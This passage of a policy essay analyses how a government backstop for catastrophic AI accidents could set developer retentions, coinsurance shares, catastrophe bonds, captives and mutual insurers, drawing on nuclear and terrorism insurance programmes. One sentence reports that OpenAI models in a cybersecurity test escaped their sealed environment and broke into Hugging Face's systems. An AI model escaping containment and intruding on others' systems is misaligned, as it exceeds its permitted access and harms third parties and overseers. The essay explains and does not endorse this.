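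Without the ceiling, the size of the retention would depend on the regulator's probability cut-off. The invented developer would retain $2 billion if the regulator ignored losses less likely than one in 100 a year, and $50 billion if the cut-off were one in 200. Even for rockets, the right cut-off is in dispute. A committee advising the FAA has recommended one in a million, which would exclude some of the rarest losses the present rule counts. Estimates of AI catastrophe are far too rough to support such distinctions.

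Both programs limit the first layer to what private insurers will sell. That makes sense if the aim is to have money ready for victims, but much less if the aim is to decide how much a rich company should stand to lose, because a developer may have many times more money than insurers will risk on it.

### The proposed AI tower

According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues sketch an AI version with about $500 million of private retention at the bottom, an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars above it, and federal money above the pool. They call these proportions illustrative, and CSIS thinks the precise figures matter less than putting federal capacity above the industry's own capital.

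That order of payment is most of what matters for taxpayers, but the figures matter a great deal for the developer's behavior. Raising the retention from $0.5 billion to $10 billion increases the hypothetical developer's expected loss from $13 million to $100 million a year, before any payments into the pool. The half-billion figure is similar to the amount of insurance on a nuclear site, and neither paper derives it from what a developer could afford to lose.

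There is some evidence that frontier developers can afford more than the proposed $500 million retention. According to CSIS, Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, three times that amount, from its own balance sheet. A negotiated settlement is easier to plan for than a sudden disaster, but this one does suggest that $500 million is well below the amount that would ruin a leading developer.

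The proposed retention looks large only when compared with the insurance available to frontier developers. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover, the most known for any of them. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's policy, has said insurers do not yet have enough capacity for frontier model providers. In older lines such as property or marine cargo, a single large company can buy billions of dollars of cover.

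### When the developer insures its retention

Suppose the invented developer had a $300 million policy like OpenAI's and a retention of $0.5 billion. Its insurer would pay the first $300 million of any accident, so the developer would pay at most $200 million and expect to lose only $5.2 million a year. With the same policy and a $10 billion retention, it would still expect to lose about $92 million a year. A small retention is therefore easier to insure away. If private limits reach the billions by 2030, as Trout and colleagues think they can, a developer could insure a $0.5 billion retention completely.

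An insured developer would stay careful only if its insurer could judge how careful it was and set the premium accordingly. Trout notes in his 2025 article that a policy with a higher limit creates more moral hazard. How well an insurer could judge a frontier developer is uncertain. CSIS reports that brokers at Gallagher Re examined restricted models such as Anthropic's Mythos and concluded in June 2026 that the market could not evaluate frontier models at all.

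Congress could forbid insurance for some of the retention, ideally the bottom, since the first $2 billion has a much larger effect per dollar than the rest. But a ban would also take away the insurer as a second source of payment for victims. The launch rules address this by requiring policies to pay from the first dollar of loss, unless the company puts the amount of its deductible in escrow or shows that it has the money free of other claims. An AI law could likewise allow an uninsured layer only if the developer had set the money aside.

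### What should the retention grow with?

A fixed dollar amount becomes outdated and treats very different companies alike. The nuclear program adjusts its figures for inflation every five years, which would be slow for an industry changing as quickly as AI. Most alternatives tie the retention to a characteristic of the developer.

Basing the retention on assets is the obvious choice if the aim is to set an amount the government can collect. At 10 percent of assets, the invented developer's retention would be $10 billion, while that of the start-up with $1 billion in assets and the same risks would be $100 million. The start-up's expected loss would then be $2.6 million a year, a tenth of what it would be with no backstop. The start-up would get more lenient treatment because it was less able to pay for the harm. Developers could also keep their retentions low by renting data centers instead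 of owning them.

Revenue is harder to hide, and it rises as more customers use a model. But a developer can cause an accident with something it has never sold. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A new laboratory might also have an extremely capable model and no revenue.

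Training compute has the advantage that the developer knows it before the dangerous work begins. A retention that rises with compute also makes growth more expensive. Suppose the hypothetical developer has a $10 billion retention and doubles its scale, which doubles the chance of every accident. With a fixed retention, its expected loss rises by $100 million a year. If the retention doubles to $20 billion too, the expected loss rises by $220 million, which is still well below the $1.29 billion in extra harm to society and the $800 million a year that the developer would earn by expanding.

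Any rule based on size has to define what it measures, and under the nuclear rules that definition can change what an owner owes by hundreds of millions of dollars. Six 120-megawatt reactors at one plant count as a single reactor, so their owner could owe $165.9 million toward another plant's accident instead of $995.6 million. The owner of a reactor below 100 megawatts owes nothing to the industry layer for it. A developer facing a compute threshold might avoid it by training several models just below it and having them work together.

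Assessed hazard is closest to what the retention is meant to cover. The NRC uses a simple hazard-based formula for small reactors, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*. The required cover is $185 times the reactor's maximum thermal power in kilowatts, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with the number of people living nearby. The licensee of a 200,000-kilowatt reactor must therefore carry $37 million of cover in a remote area and $74 million in a crowded one, which is the most the rule requires.

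An AI version might count the power grids that an agent controls, or use tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. But tests can miss things, so if good results lowered a developer's retention, it would have less at stake in the accidents that the tests had failed to anticipate. It would be safer to base a minimum retention on assets and compute, and use assessed hazard only to raise it. Developers that did well on the tests could pay a lower fee instead.

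### One event or a thousand

Retentions usually apply to each event, and with AI it may be hard to say what counts as one event. A defect in a model might cost 1,000 business customers $30 million each. If these losses count as one $30 billion event, a developer with a $0.5 billion retention pays $0.5 billion. If each customer's loss counts as a separate event, every loss falls below the retention, so the developer owes the full $30 billion and the backstop pays nothing.

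This problem rarely arises with reactors. CSIS points out that a nuclear accident happens at a known site and causes one localized loss, while a faulty model could fail at thousands of unrelated businesses. Trout and colleagues recommend that AI insurance policies specify what makes several losses count as one. A backstop would need the same definition, and it should be written before anyone knows which reading would favor the developer.

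A law could also cap the total a developer pays in retentions each year, so that a run of medium-sized accidents would not ruin it. But a developer that reached the cap in March would pay no retention on further accidents until January, perhaps while the same faulty model was still running.

The nuclear program limits how much an operator pays in a year, but not how much debt it can incur in that year. If two accidents happen in the same year, the NRC can reduce an operator's installments, but the operator must pay the difference later with interest, so each accident still costs it money. The drawback is that the second layer fills slowly. The whole industry would pay at most about $2.3 billion a year after an accident, so filling the layer would take more than six years unless Congress advanced the money, and an AI developer could easily fail in that time.

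### Making sure the money is there

A retention deters only if the developer expects to pay it, and it helps victims only if the money is still available after the accident. Nuclear operators must prove every year that they could pay their share of the second layer. As proof, the NRC accepts a surety bond (another company's guarantee), a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay), a revolving loan or government securities in escrow. It also accepts a certified financial statement showing that the operator could raise the cash within three months.

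Escrow is the safest of these and probably the most expensive. If the hypothetical developer put $10 billion into government securities earning 4 percent, when it could have earned 10 percent by investing in its business, escrow would cost it $600 million a year, six times its expected loss from the retention. The developer would still own the money, so it would still have a reason to be careful. But escrow would cost a careful developer as much as a reckless one, and many smaller companies could not afford it.

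A letter of credit ties up less cash. The bank takes on the risk that the developer won't repay it, so it will examine the developer's finances closely, but perhaps not its safety work. The financial statement is the cheapest option but would be the weakest for AI, because a catastrophe could drive away the customers whose payments the forecast relied on.

If a nuclear operator doesn't pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf and take a lien, a legal claim, on all its property. If the operator can reimburse the NRC but doesn't within 120 days, the NRC can move to suspend its license. A lien on an AI developer would cover its data centers, but the government might have to sell them just after the accident made their value collapse.

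Catastrophe bonds would raise the money from investors. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) describes a version for AI. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a catastrophe that meets the bond's definition occurs, the money goes toward the damage and the investors lose it. The full amount is set aside from the start, so nobody has to collect it from a bankrupt company.

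The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would demand 10 to 14 percent a year in return, which is the expected loss plus four to six times that amount. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their payments could support $350 million to $500 million in bonds. AI Frontiers suggests the market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even then, it would cover at most half of a single $10 billion retention.

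A bond transfers the loss from the developer to investors, as insurance does, so its effect on the developer's care depends on its price. At 10 to 14 percent a year, a bond covering a $0.5 billion retention would cost $50 million to $70 million a year, against an expected annual loss of $13 million. The developer would buy one only if it disliked risk or the law required it. But if a safeguard halved the danger and investors recognized this and halved their price, the developer would save $25 million to $35 million a year, compared with $6.5 million under an uninsured retention.

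To make such pricing possible, the proposal would tie each developer's payments to an independent index of its safety practices. Trout and colleagues doubt that bond markets can price the risk, because outsiders know much less than the developers and someone would still have to assess it before the bonds could be priced. Such bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover. A payout triggered by court awards of damages would be accurate but slow. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses would avoid disputes over which developer was to blame, but would weaken each developer's reason to prevent losses.

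### Insurers that developers own

A developer can also insure itself through a captive, an insurance company it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this, and CSIS says Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. CSIS calls a captive "a balance sheet partition", since the developer is moving its own money from one part of the group to another.

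Trout would require developers to insure against catastrophe but bar them from using "pure" captives, which insure only their owner. He wants a specialized insurer, ideally an industry mutual, so that somebody outside the company examines its risks. This is a good reason not to rely on a captive to inspect its owner, but a weaker reason to forbid captives from holding the retention. A retention is meant to make the developer's owners bear the loss. If a developer puts $10 billion into a captive and an accident uses it up, the developer's owners lose $10 billion that an outside insurer would have covered.

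A captive may have too little money to pay its claims. A start-up could put $100 million into one and have it issue a $10 billion policy. A careless regulator would accept this, but the captive could pay victims only one percent of what it promised. A captive can also buy reinsurance, which shifts the loss from the developer to other insurers. A regulator would therefore have to count only the cash and safe securities the captive holds, stop the parent company from borrowing them back, and subtract any risk the captive has passed on to other insurers.

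## Should developers also pay a share of losses above that layer?

Once a loss passes the retention, the developer's bill stops growing. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets, a $10 billion retention and free government cover above it. One of its agents starts failing across several power grids, and the damage has already reached $12 billion. Shutting down every copy of the agent would prevent another $5 billion of damage but cost the developer $300 million in refunds and lost sales. The developer will owe $10 billion whatever it does, so the shutdown would leave it $300 million worse off. Its managers might still order the shutdown out of conscience or fear of prosecution.

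Coinsurance gives developers a reason to prevent losses above the retention. If the developer had to pay 10 percent of those losses, the further $5 billion of damage would cost it $500 million, and shutting down the agent would save it money. At 5 percent, the damage would cost it only $250 million, and leaving the agent running would be cheaper. Even at 10 percent, the developer would reject any safeguard that prevents losses of less than ten times what the safeguard costs.

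The share also affects what the developer does before an accident. For a loss of L billion dollars, where L is more than 10, it now pays, in billions,

10 + 0.1 × (L − 10)

until its assets run out, at a loss of $910 billion. The $50 billion accident would cost it $14 billion instead of $10 billion, and the $1 trillion accident would take all $100 billion it has. Its expected loss rises from $100 million to $210 million a year, and the trillion-dollar accident accounts for $90 million of the increase. The table gives the yearly value of four kinds of safeguard.

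| Safeguard | Saves society | Saves developer, no backstop | Saves developer, $10 billion retention | Saves developer, retention plus 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of the $50 billion accident | $125 million | $125 million | $25 million | $35 million |
| Halve the damage from the $50 billion accident | $125 million | $125 million | nothing | $12.5 million |
| Halve the chance of the $1 trillion accident | $500 million | $50 million | $5 million | $50 million |
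| Halve the damage from the $1 trillion accident | $500 million | nothing | nothing | $41 million |

A backstop with coinsurance works better than ordinary liability for containing the worst accident. Without a backstop, the developer's bill stops growing at $100 billion. With a 10 percent share, the developer reaches that $100 billion only at much higher losses, so it has a reason to limit the damage over a far wider range. But it has a much weaker incentive to prevent or contain a $50 billion accident, which it could have paid for in full.

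Raising the retention to about $28.3 billion, with no coinsurance, would also leave the developer with an expected loss of $210 million a year, but the developer would still save nothing by halving the damage from the trillion-dollar accident. The total a developer stands to lose affects whether it takes a risk at all, but how hard it then tries to keep an accident small depends on its share of each additional dollar of damage.

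### Flat, rising and capped shares

A flat share is the same percentage at every loss above the retention. A rising share starts low and increases as the loss grows. A cap limits the developer's total payment. All the versions below have a $10 billion retention.

| Share above the retention | Expected loss per year | Saving from halving the $50 billion damage | Saving from halving the $1 trillion damage | Loss at which the bill stops growing |
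|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 5% | $160 million | $6 million | $25 million | $1.81 trillion |
| Flat 10% | $210 million | $12.5 million | $41 million | $910 billion |
| Flat 20% | $230 million | $25 million | nothing | $460 billion |
| 5% up to $100 billion, then 10% | $200 million | $6 million | $45.5 million | $955 billion |
| 10%, with total payments capped at $50 billion | $160 million | $12.5 million | nothing | $410 billion |

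Doubling the flat share from 10 to 20 percent makes the developer care more about the $50 billion accident. But it also bankrupts the developer at a loss of $460 billion, so halving the damage from a trillion-dollar accident no longer saves it anything. To preserve the incentive up to a given loss, lawmakers can set the share by dividing the $90 billion the developer has left after its retention by the part of the loss above the retention. That gives 9.1 percent for a loss of $1 trillion and 4.5 percent for $2 trillion. Nobody knows how large an AI catastrophe could be, so lawmakers choosing a share are partly guessing which accidents are worth containing.

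A rising share keeps the developer's money in reserve for the worst losses. That makes sense if catastrophes are the main worry, but it weakens the incentive to contain medium-sized accidents, which are more likely and which engineers probably understand better. A cap is harder to defend. The capped 10 percent share and the flat 5 percent share produce almost the same expected loss, and both leave the developer solvent after the trillion-dollar accident, but the flat share still gives the developer a financial reason to contain that accident. If the aim is to avoid bankruptcy, a lower share without a cap seems better.

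### How the terrorism program divides a loss

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act combines a deductible, coinsurance and a cap. Congress passed it in 2002, after insurers had lost about $60 billion in today's money on the September 11 attacks. The government reimburses insurers for part of what they pay out on terrorism claims and charges nothing for this in advance. In return, insurers must offer terrorism cover with their commercial property and casualty policies. Businesses can decline it, but roughly 60 to 80 percent buy it.

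Baird Webel, an economist at the Congressional Research Service, explains the steps in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (Webel, 2025). The legal text is in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Certification | The Treasury secretary must certify the attack, which must have caused more than $5 million in insured losses |
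| Trigger | The Treasury pays only if insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in the year |
| Deductible | Each insurer bears losses up to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines |
| Federal share | Above the deductible, the Treasury pays 80 percent and the insurer 20 percent |
| Cap | Neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has met its deductible pays for losses above $100 billion in a year |
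| Recoupment | The Treasury recovers some or all of its money through surcharges on commercial policies |

Suppose an attack costs one insurer $11 billion, and that insurer collected $5 billion in premiums the year before. Its deductible is $1 billion, and it pays 20 percent of the next $10 billion. It bears $3 billion in total, and the Treasury pays the other $8 billion. The law then requires the Treasury to collect 140 percent of its $8 billion, or $11.2 billion, from surcharges. Insurers took in $319 billion in premiums for the covered lines in 2024, so the surcharges would equal about 3.5 percent of that year's premiums.

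The Treasury's duty to recoup what it pays weakens as losses grow. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2026 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2025) sets the retention for the whole industry at $58.7 billion. For a larger loss, the Treasury must recover 140 percent of the difference between $58.7 billion and what insurers bore themselves. If an attack cost $90 billion and insurers bore $34 billion, the Treasury would pay $56 billion but would have to recover only about $34.5 billion. It could choose to recover more through further surcharges of up to 3 percent of premiums. Taxpayers therefore make a profit on medium-sized attacks but may lose heavily on the largest.

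Small insurers can also lose more than their deductible without the industry's losses reaching the trigger. An insurer with $100 million in premiums has a $20 million deductible, but if an attack costs it $150 million and no other insurer has losses, it bears the full amount because the industry's total is below the $200 million trigger.

Congress has made insurers bear more of the losses over time. It raised the deductible from 7 percent of premiums in 2003 to 20 percent, and the insurers' share above it from 10 percent to 20 percent. An AI law could do the same, starting developers at a low share and raising it on a fixed schedule as their assets grew. But Congress never changed the $100 billion cap, which would be nearly $180 billion if it had kept up with inflation.

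These rules are untested because no attack has ever qualified. As Webel noted in *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2022), even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing caused less than $5 million in losses under the covered policies. Nobody knows whether a Treasury secretary would collect surcharges of 140 percent from businesses recovering from a huge attack.

Lawmakers originally intended the program to last three years. It now expires at the end of 2027, and Congress is close to renewing it. The House voted 373 to 15 on June 29, 2026, to extend it through 2034, according to Carrier Management (2026). The House bill would also raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million starting in 2029, according to a committee report (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 by unanimous consent on September 28, as Hemenway reported in *Full Senate Passes Measure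 to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026). Congress did not appear to have reconciled the differences between the two bills by early December.

### Who pays, and who could have prevented the loss

Insurers pay the program's coinsurance, and policyholders pay its recoupment surcharges. Neither group causes attacks or can do much to stop them. An insurer that bears 20 percent of a loss has a reason to charge more for a poorly protected building. But insurers provide 30 to 35 percent of terrorism cover without a separate charge, so owners with that cover may save nothing by protecting their buildings better. Webel also points out that terrorists change their methods, which makes precautions less effective. The surcharges do even less to encourage prevention, since a bakery in Ohio could pay one after an attack on an office tower in Chicago.

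This arrangement suits the program's purpose of keeping terrorism insurance available so that lenders would keep financing buildings. It suits AI much less, because a frontier developer can test its model, restrict what it does and shut it off. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) cites the terrorism program as one precedent for a three-tier system in which developers must buy liability insurance, an industry pool absorbs recurring losses, and the federal government reinsures the extreme ones. If that reinsurance used the terrorism program's loss-sharing rules, insurers would bear the 20 percent share. It would affect developers only through their premiums, and only if insurers could tell a careful developer from a careless one.

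The federal terrorism insurance program also covers only losses that private policies cover. Most commercial policies exclude damage from nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, so the program would pay little after the attacks that seem most likely to cause enormous losses. If an AI backstop worked the same way and insurers excluded AI damage, the government would have no insured losses to share, and nobody would owe coinsurance. Requiring developers to pay a share of losses whether or not they are insured would avoid this.

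Copying the $100 billion cap would limit the invented developer's payment after the trillion-dollar accident to $19 billion, made up of its $10 billion retention and 10 percent of the next $90 billion. Victims would be left with $900 billion in uncompensated losses. The developer's expected loss would be $129 million a year instead of $210 million, and it would have no financial reason to contain an accident once losses passed $100 billion.

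### When the share bankrupts the developer

A large share of the losses can remove the developer's incentive to limit further damage. Once its managers expect the damage to pass $910 billion, they know the company will fail, and another $100 billion of damage makes no difference to its owners. The managers might even gamble on an untested repair that could save the company but could also increase the damage.

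A lower share lets a developer stay solvent through larger losses, but only if it is rich. A company with $20 billion in assets and a $10 billion retention would run out of money at a loss of $110 billion if its share were 10 percent. To stay solvent up to $1 trillion, it would need a share of about 1 percent, and it would then reject any safeguard that prevented losses of less than a hundred times its cost. The start-up with $1 billion in assets would run out of money before it reached the coinsurance. Developers like these need some other restraint, such as a fee charged before they train a model.

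Even a rich developer may run short of cash long before it runs out of assets. If the invented developer could raise only $20 billion quickly, because the rest of its money was invested in data centers, it too would be in trouble at a loss of $110 billion. The law also has to say who pays victims when the developer cannot pay in full. After the trillion-dollar accident, the developer would owe $109 billion but have only $100 billion, so victims would be left $9 billion short unless the government paid the difference.

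### When the developer insures its share

A developer could buy insurance for its 10 percent share, which is $4 billion for the $50 billion accident. Trout and colleagues think AI cover on that scale is achievable by 2030, but only if insurers work together on tools such as incident databases and safety standards. If an insurer paid the $4 billion, the developer would again lose $10 billion however well it contained the accident, apart from any effect on its premium. Nobody is likely to sell one company the $90 billion of protection it would need for the trillion-dollar accident, because the reinsurance industry had about $650 billion of capital in 2025 to cover every kind of risk. Insurance would therefore undo the coinsurance mainly for medium-sized accidents.

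In a 2015 provision of the U.S. Code, Congress declared it desirable to encourage private reinsurance against terrorism, so that insurers in the terrorism program can pass on their losses. Reinsurance helps them offer more cover, but an AI law meant to keep developers exposed would have to forbid them to insure their share of losses.

A ban that mentioned only insurance would be easy to get around. A developer could issue a catastrophe bond, or write contracts that make its customers or cloud providers reimburse its share. One remedy is to require any such payment to go to the Treasury on top of what the developer owes, so that the developer gains nothing by arranging it. The drawback of a ban is that insurers would have no money at risk in that layer, and so no reason to inspect the developer because of it. This matters less if the developer must still insure part of its retention, because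 that insurer would examine the same models.

### Paying later, from revenue or in shares

Paying in installments would let a developer survive a bill it could not pay all at once. The effect on its incentives depends first on the interest charged. Suppose the invented developer could pay its $14 billion for the $50 billion accident in ten equal yearly installments, starting a year after the accident. If it earns 10 percent a year on its investments, an interest-free plan would cost it the equivalent of $8.6 billion paid at the time of the accident. A plan at a government interest rate of 4 percent would cost it the equivalent of $10.6 billion. The plan would have to charge 10 percent interest to preserve the full $14 billion burden.

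Installments can also keep the company in business, which protects its owners' future profits. If those profits are again worth $200 billion, a trillion-dollar accident that closes the company costs the owners $300 billion. If the company can instead pay the $109 billion it owes over time, with full interest, the owners lose only that amount. The accident's contribution to their expected loss falls from $300 million to $109 million a year.

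Installments also weaken the incentive to contain the damage. With immediate payment, halving the damage to $500 billion would save the company and reduce the owners' loss from $300 billion to $59 billion. With installments, it would reduce their loss only from $109 billion to $59 billion. Installments do preserve some incentive at losses where an immediate bill would already have ruined the company, because every further $1 billion of damage still adds $100 million to its debt. That might be a reasonable exchange if many businesses depend on the developer, but it makes an accident cheaper for the developer's owners.

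Payments linked to revenue would rise and fall with what the developer could afford. But if the law took 5 percent of revenue for ten years, a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue would pay $20 billion whether the accident had done $200 billion of damage or $1 trillion. The law would have to base the total owed on the damage and let the number of years vary. Even then, a developer that never expected to finish paying would have little reason to keep the debt from growing.

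The developer could also pay by issuing new shares to the government, which would require no cash. If investors still valued the company at $300 billion after the accident, the government would receive about 36 percent of it for a $109 billion debt, and the existing owners would bear the loss because their stake would shrink. But a catastrophe would probably destroy much of the company's value, and if that value fell to $80 billion, issuing shares could not cover the debt.

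Congress could avoid arguments over the price by fixing a formula in advance, such as one percent of the company for every $3 billion owed. The government would still receive about 36 percent, now worth $29 billion, and further damage would still reduce the owners' stake. But both this arrangement and a claim on revenue would give the government a financial interest in the developer's growth. Officials deciding whether to let the company train a larger model would know that refusing might reduce what the Treasury collected.

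## Would sharing losses lead rival developers to police one another?

A retrospective assessment is a charge that companies owe after an accident, even if another company caused it. In the nuclear program, if the damage from an accident exceeds the site's insurance, every operator of a large reactor, including the one at fault, owes an equal share of the rest, up to a fixed amount.

This rule gives each operator a reason to care how the others run their plants, because it may have to pay for their mistakes. But it also means that when an operator causes an accident, companies that had no part in it pay most of the shared layer. If N members split the layer equally, the member at fault pays 1/N of it. With 95 reactors, that is about 1 percent per reactor. With five AI developers it would be 20 percent, so a small industry would leave more of the loss with the developer at fault and also give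 each rival more to lose from that developer's mistakes.

### Five developers and one accident

Suppose five frontier developers each have $100 billion in assets and a 0.5 percent yearly chance of causing a $50 billion accident. Each has a $10 billion retention, and an industry pool pays the next $40 billion. If Developer A has an accident, the amount it owes beyond its retention depends on the pool's assessment rule.

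| How the members divide the $40 billion | Developer A pays | Each of the other four pays |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| By computing power, if A has 40% of the total | $16 billion | $6 billion |
| By computing power, if A has 8% of the total | $3.2 billion | $9.2 billion |
| Only the other members pay | nothing | $10 billion |
| A pays half, the others split the rest | $20 billion | $5 billion |
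| A pays until its assets run out | $40 billion | nothing |

Under equal shares, each developer expects to lose $90 million a year from its own accidents of this kind and $160 million from the other four developers' accidents. The total, $250 million, is the same as if each developer paid only for its own accidents, but nearly two-thirds of it now depends on what other companies do. If A halves its chance of an accident, it saves $45 million a year, compared with $125 million if it paid the full cost of its own accidents. Its rivals save the other $80 million, or $20 million each.

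Suppose the safeguard that halves the chance of an accident costs $60 million a year. A would buy it if A paid for its own accidents, but in the pool A won't buy it unless its rivals can make it do so. Inspecting A would cost a rival $30 million a year, so each rival would rather leave the job to somebody else. The four could share one inspector for $7.5 million each, which would be well worth paying if the inspector could make A buy the safeguard.

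The pool does better than free government cover above $10 billion, under which A would save only $25 million. But if only the other members pay, A is no more exposed than it would be under that cover.

### Making rivals pay what one developer cannot

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a version based on state insurance guaranty associations, which charge surviving insurers for a failed insurer's unpaid claims. If a developer could not pay the full cost of a catastrophe, all the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. To limit moral hazard, Friedman prefers to make the developer at fault spend everything it has first. In the example, A could pay the whole $50 billion, so its rivals would owe nothing and A would keep its full incentive to prevent the accident.

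Shared liability would then matter only for accidents too big for one company to pay for. Suppose each of the five also has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a trillion-dollar accident. If A caused one, it would lose its $100 billion and the other four would owe the remaining $900 billion. They would have only $400 billion between them, so with no limit on assessments, all five would go bankrupt. The industry would have $500 billion at stake instead of $100 billion. Halving A's chance of the accident would therefore be worth $250 million a year to the five together, compared with $50 million to A alone. Each developer would expect to lose $400 million a year from its rivals' trillion-dollar accidents.

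A government is unlikely to bankrupt every leading AI company at once. Capping the assessment at a fixed amount would therefore make it more credible, but neither A nor its rivals would pay anything for damage above the shared layer.

Friedman also worries about bankrupting the developer at fault, which might be close to a major safety breakthrough, or whose staff and technology might end up at less scrupulous companies. He suggests alternatives such as a fixed dollar trigger or a decision by a designated authority. I expect that letting an authority decide would weaken deterrence, because a developer facing ruin could nearly always argue that it was too valuable to lose. His suggestion to treat the other developers' payments as loans is more promising. Developer A would eventually owe the full $40 billion, and its exposure would be restored if it survived to repay the money with full interest.

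He would divide the bill according to each developer's riskiness, using a formula with inputs such as computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its AI revenue. These inputs all measure size, so a developer that doubled its testing would pay the same, although he argues that safer developers would pay less. The formula would discourage growth slightly. If A doubled its computing power while four equal rivals didn't grow, its share of the $40 billion pool would rise from 20 to 33 percent. Its expected payments for its rivals' $50 billion accidents would rise by about $107 million a year, while doubling in size would bring in another $800 million.

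Friedman argues that any remaining moral hazard could even help, because developers that thought their rivals were becoming reckless would have more reason to press them to stop. This works only if developers can see what their rivals are doing and penalize them for it.

Assessments may also come due when developers are least able to pay. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could set off a stock sell-off and tighten credit. Each of the five developers might then have to raise $8 billion just as investors were withdrawing. Collecting some of the money in advance would help, though it would tie up capital.

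### What nuclear operators built

American nuclear operators police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they set up in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit and grade each plant about every two years. INPO shows the operators' chief executives how their plants compare and keeps the grades confidential.

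The operators also own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that insures their plants against damage and long shutdowns. A large claim uses up money that belongs to all the members, and NEIL can charge them extra premiums if its funds run short. It also bases premiums partly on safety ratings. Trout and colleagues consider NEIL critical to the industry's self-regulation and think mutuals have the best historical record of combining private governance with lasting financial protection. But NEIL covers the operators' own property and income, while an AI mutual would mainly have to cover harm to other people.

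The operators probably created this system mainly because they feared another Three Mile Island and were under pressure from government, not because they shared liability. Congress introduced retrospective assessments in 1975, initially at $5 million a reactor, but the operators did not set up INPO until almost four years later, after the accident. The accident cost them nothing in assessments, because the claims stayed within the first layer. But it threatened the future of every reactor, since the public and the regulator might turn against the whole industry. A presidential commission had also urged the industry to set its own standards of excellence and police them.

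Shared losses may still have helped keep the system going. Congress raised the maximum assessment to $63 million a reactor in 1988, and NEIL's members share losses on their own plants as well. The separate effect of these payments is hard to measure because we can't observe how the industry would have developed without them. Trout and colleagues describe shared liability for AI as a way to formalize the financial interest developers already have in the industry's reputation, and that description fits the nuclear history.

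Nuclear operators had two further advantages. Most were utilities with regional monopolies, so they lost few customers by helping another operator run its plant better. Their regulator could also close a plant. In 1987, more than seven years after INPO began work, the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty.

### An insurer owned by AI developers

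In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani propose a mutual insurer for frontier developers that would enforce safety standards, organize peer reviews of incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that courts are slow and poorly equipped to handle AI, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, so experts never investigate what went wrong.

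Peer review could fill that gap, but a frank account of an accident would also help the people suing the developer. Trout and colleagues want governments to change liability and court disclosure rules so that companies have less reason to hide or destroy incident data. Keeping reviews out of court would encourage frankness but could make it harder for victims to prove their case. One compromise would protect the reviewers' opinions but leave the underlying logs open to the court.

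The case for pooling research is stronger. Suppose A develops a tool that cuts the chance of a $50 billion accident by a tenth. If every developer paid for its own accidents, A would save $25 million a year whether or not it gave the tool to its rivals. In the equal-shares pool, it would save $9 million a year by keeping the tool to itself and $25 million by sharing it. The extra $16 million a year would give A a reason to share, though it might not be enough if the tool also made its rivals' products more attractive.

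The specialized mutual insurer that Trout proposed in 2025 would have a monopoly, so it could not lose members to a competitor with laxer standards. He thinks it is unlikely to form unless the government requires developers to buy insurance. Trout and colleagues propose that the mutual work with conventional insurers, as NEIL does, but they don't expect those insurers to supply most of the money.

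They also want the mutual to be independent enough of any single member to act as a check on the industry. With five members, independence from the members as a group matters more, because three could form a majority and every member would save money if the standards were lax. A government layer above the pool would make this worse, because the members would have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond their own layer. Outside directors, published standards and a regulator with the power to reject those standards might help.

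Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who proposed the mutual, all have a commercial interest in it. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, and Trout works there. In an earlier article, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, they say that the company is developing the technical standards, audits and risk models that insurers need to price AI risk. A developers' mutual would need all of these. Kvist is also a former product lead at Anthropic, a likely member of the mutual.

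The same article offers a precedent from 1752, when Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance mutual in Philadelphia that encouraged members to build in brick. Its members could see one another's houses from the street, and a fire in one could spread to the next. An accident at one AI developer could similarly damage the reputation of the others, but developers cannot see one another's training runs.

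### Competition and secrets

Competition gives developers a reason to skimp on safety. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that a company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may then lose the investors who fund its next model. A standard that binds every developer would remove much of that disadvantage. Thomas proposes that the industry write binding rules under government oversight, as parts of the financial industry do.

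Rivals can insure one another. Friedman cites the mutuals that many of the largest American law firms formed, and shipowners' mutual clubs cover more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. But a shipping club can spread its losses over many ships, while in a mutual of five developers, all the members' models might have the same flaw.

Competition could also distort inspections. A's rivals would gain customers if an inspector stopped A from releasing a model, so they would have a reason to exaggerate its faults. But they would know that A's staff would inspect them next, which might make everyone lenient. Inspectors from a rival laboratory could also learn valuable training methods. The mutual could instead use its own permanent staff under strict confidentiality rules, but it would have to hire people who understood the newest models, and most of them work for the companies under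 inspection.

### Antitrust law and the voluntary accord

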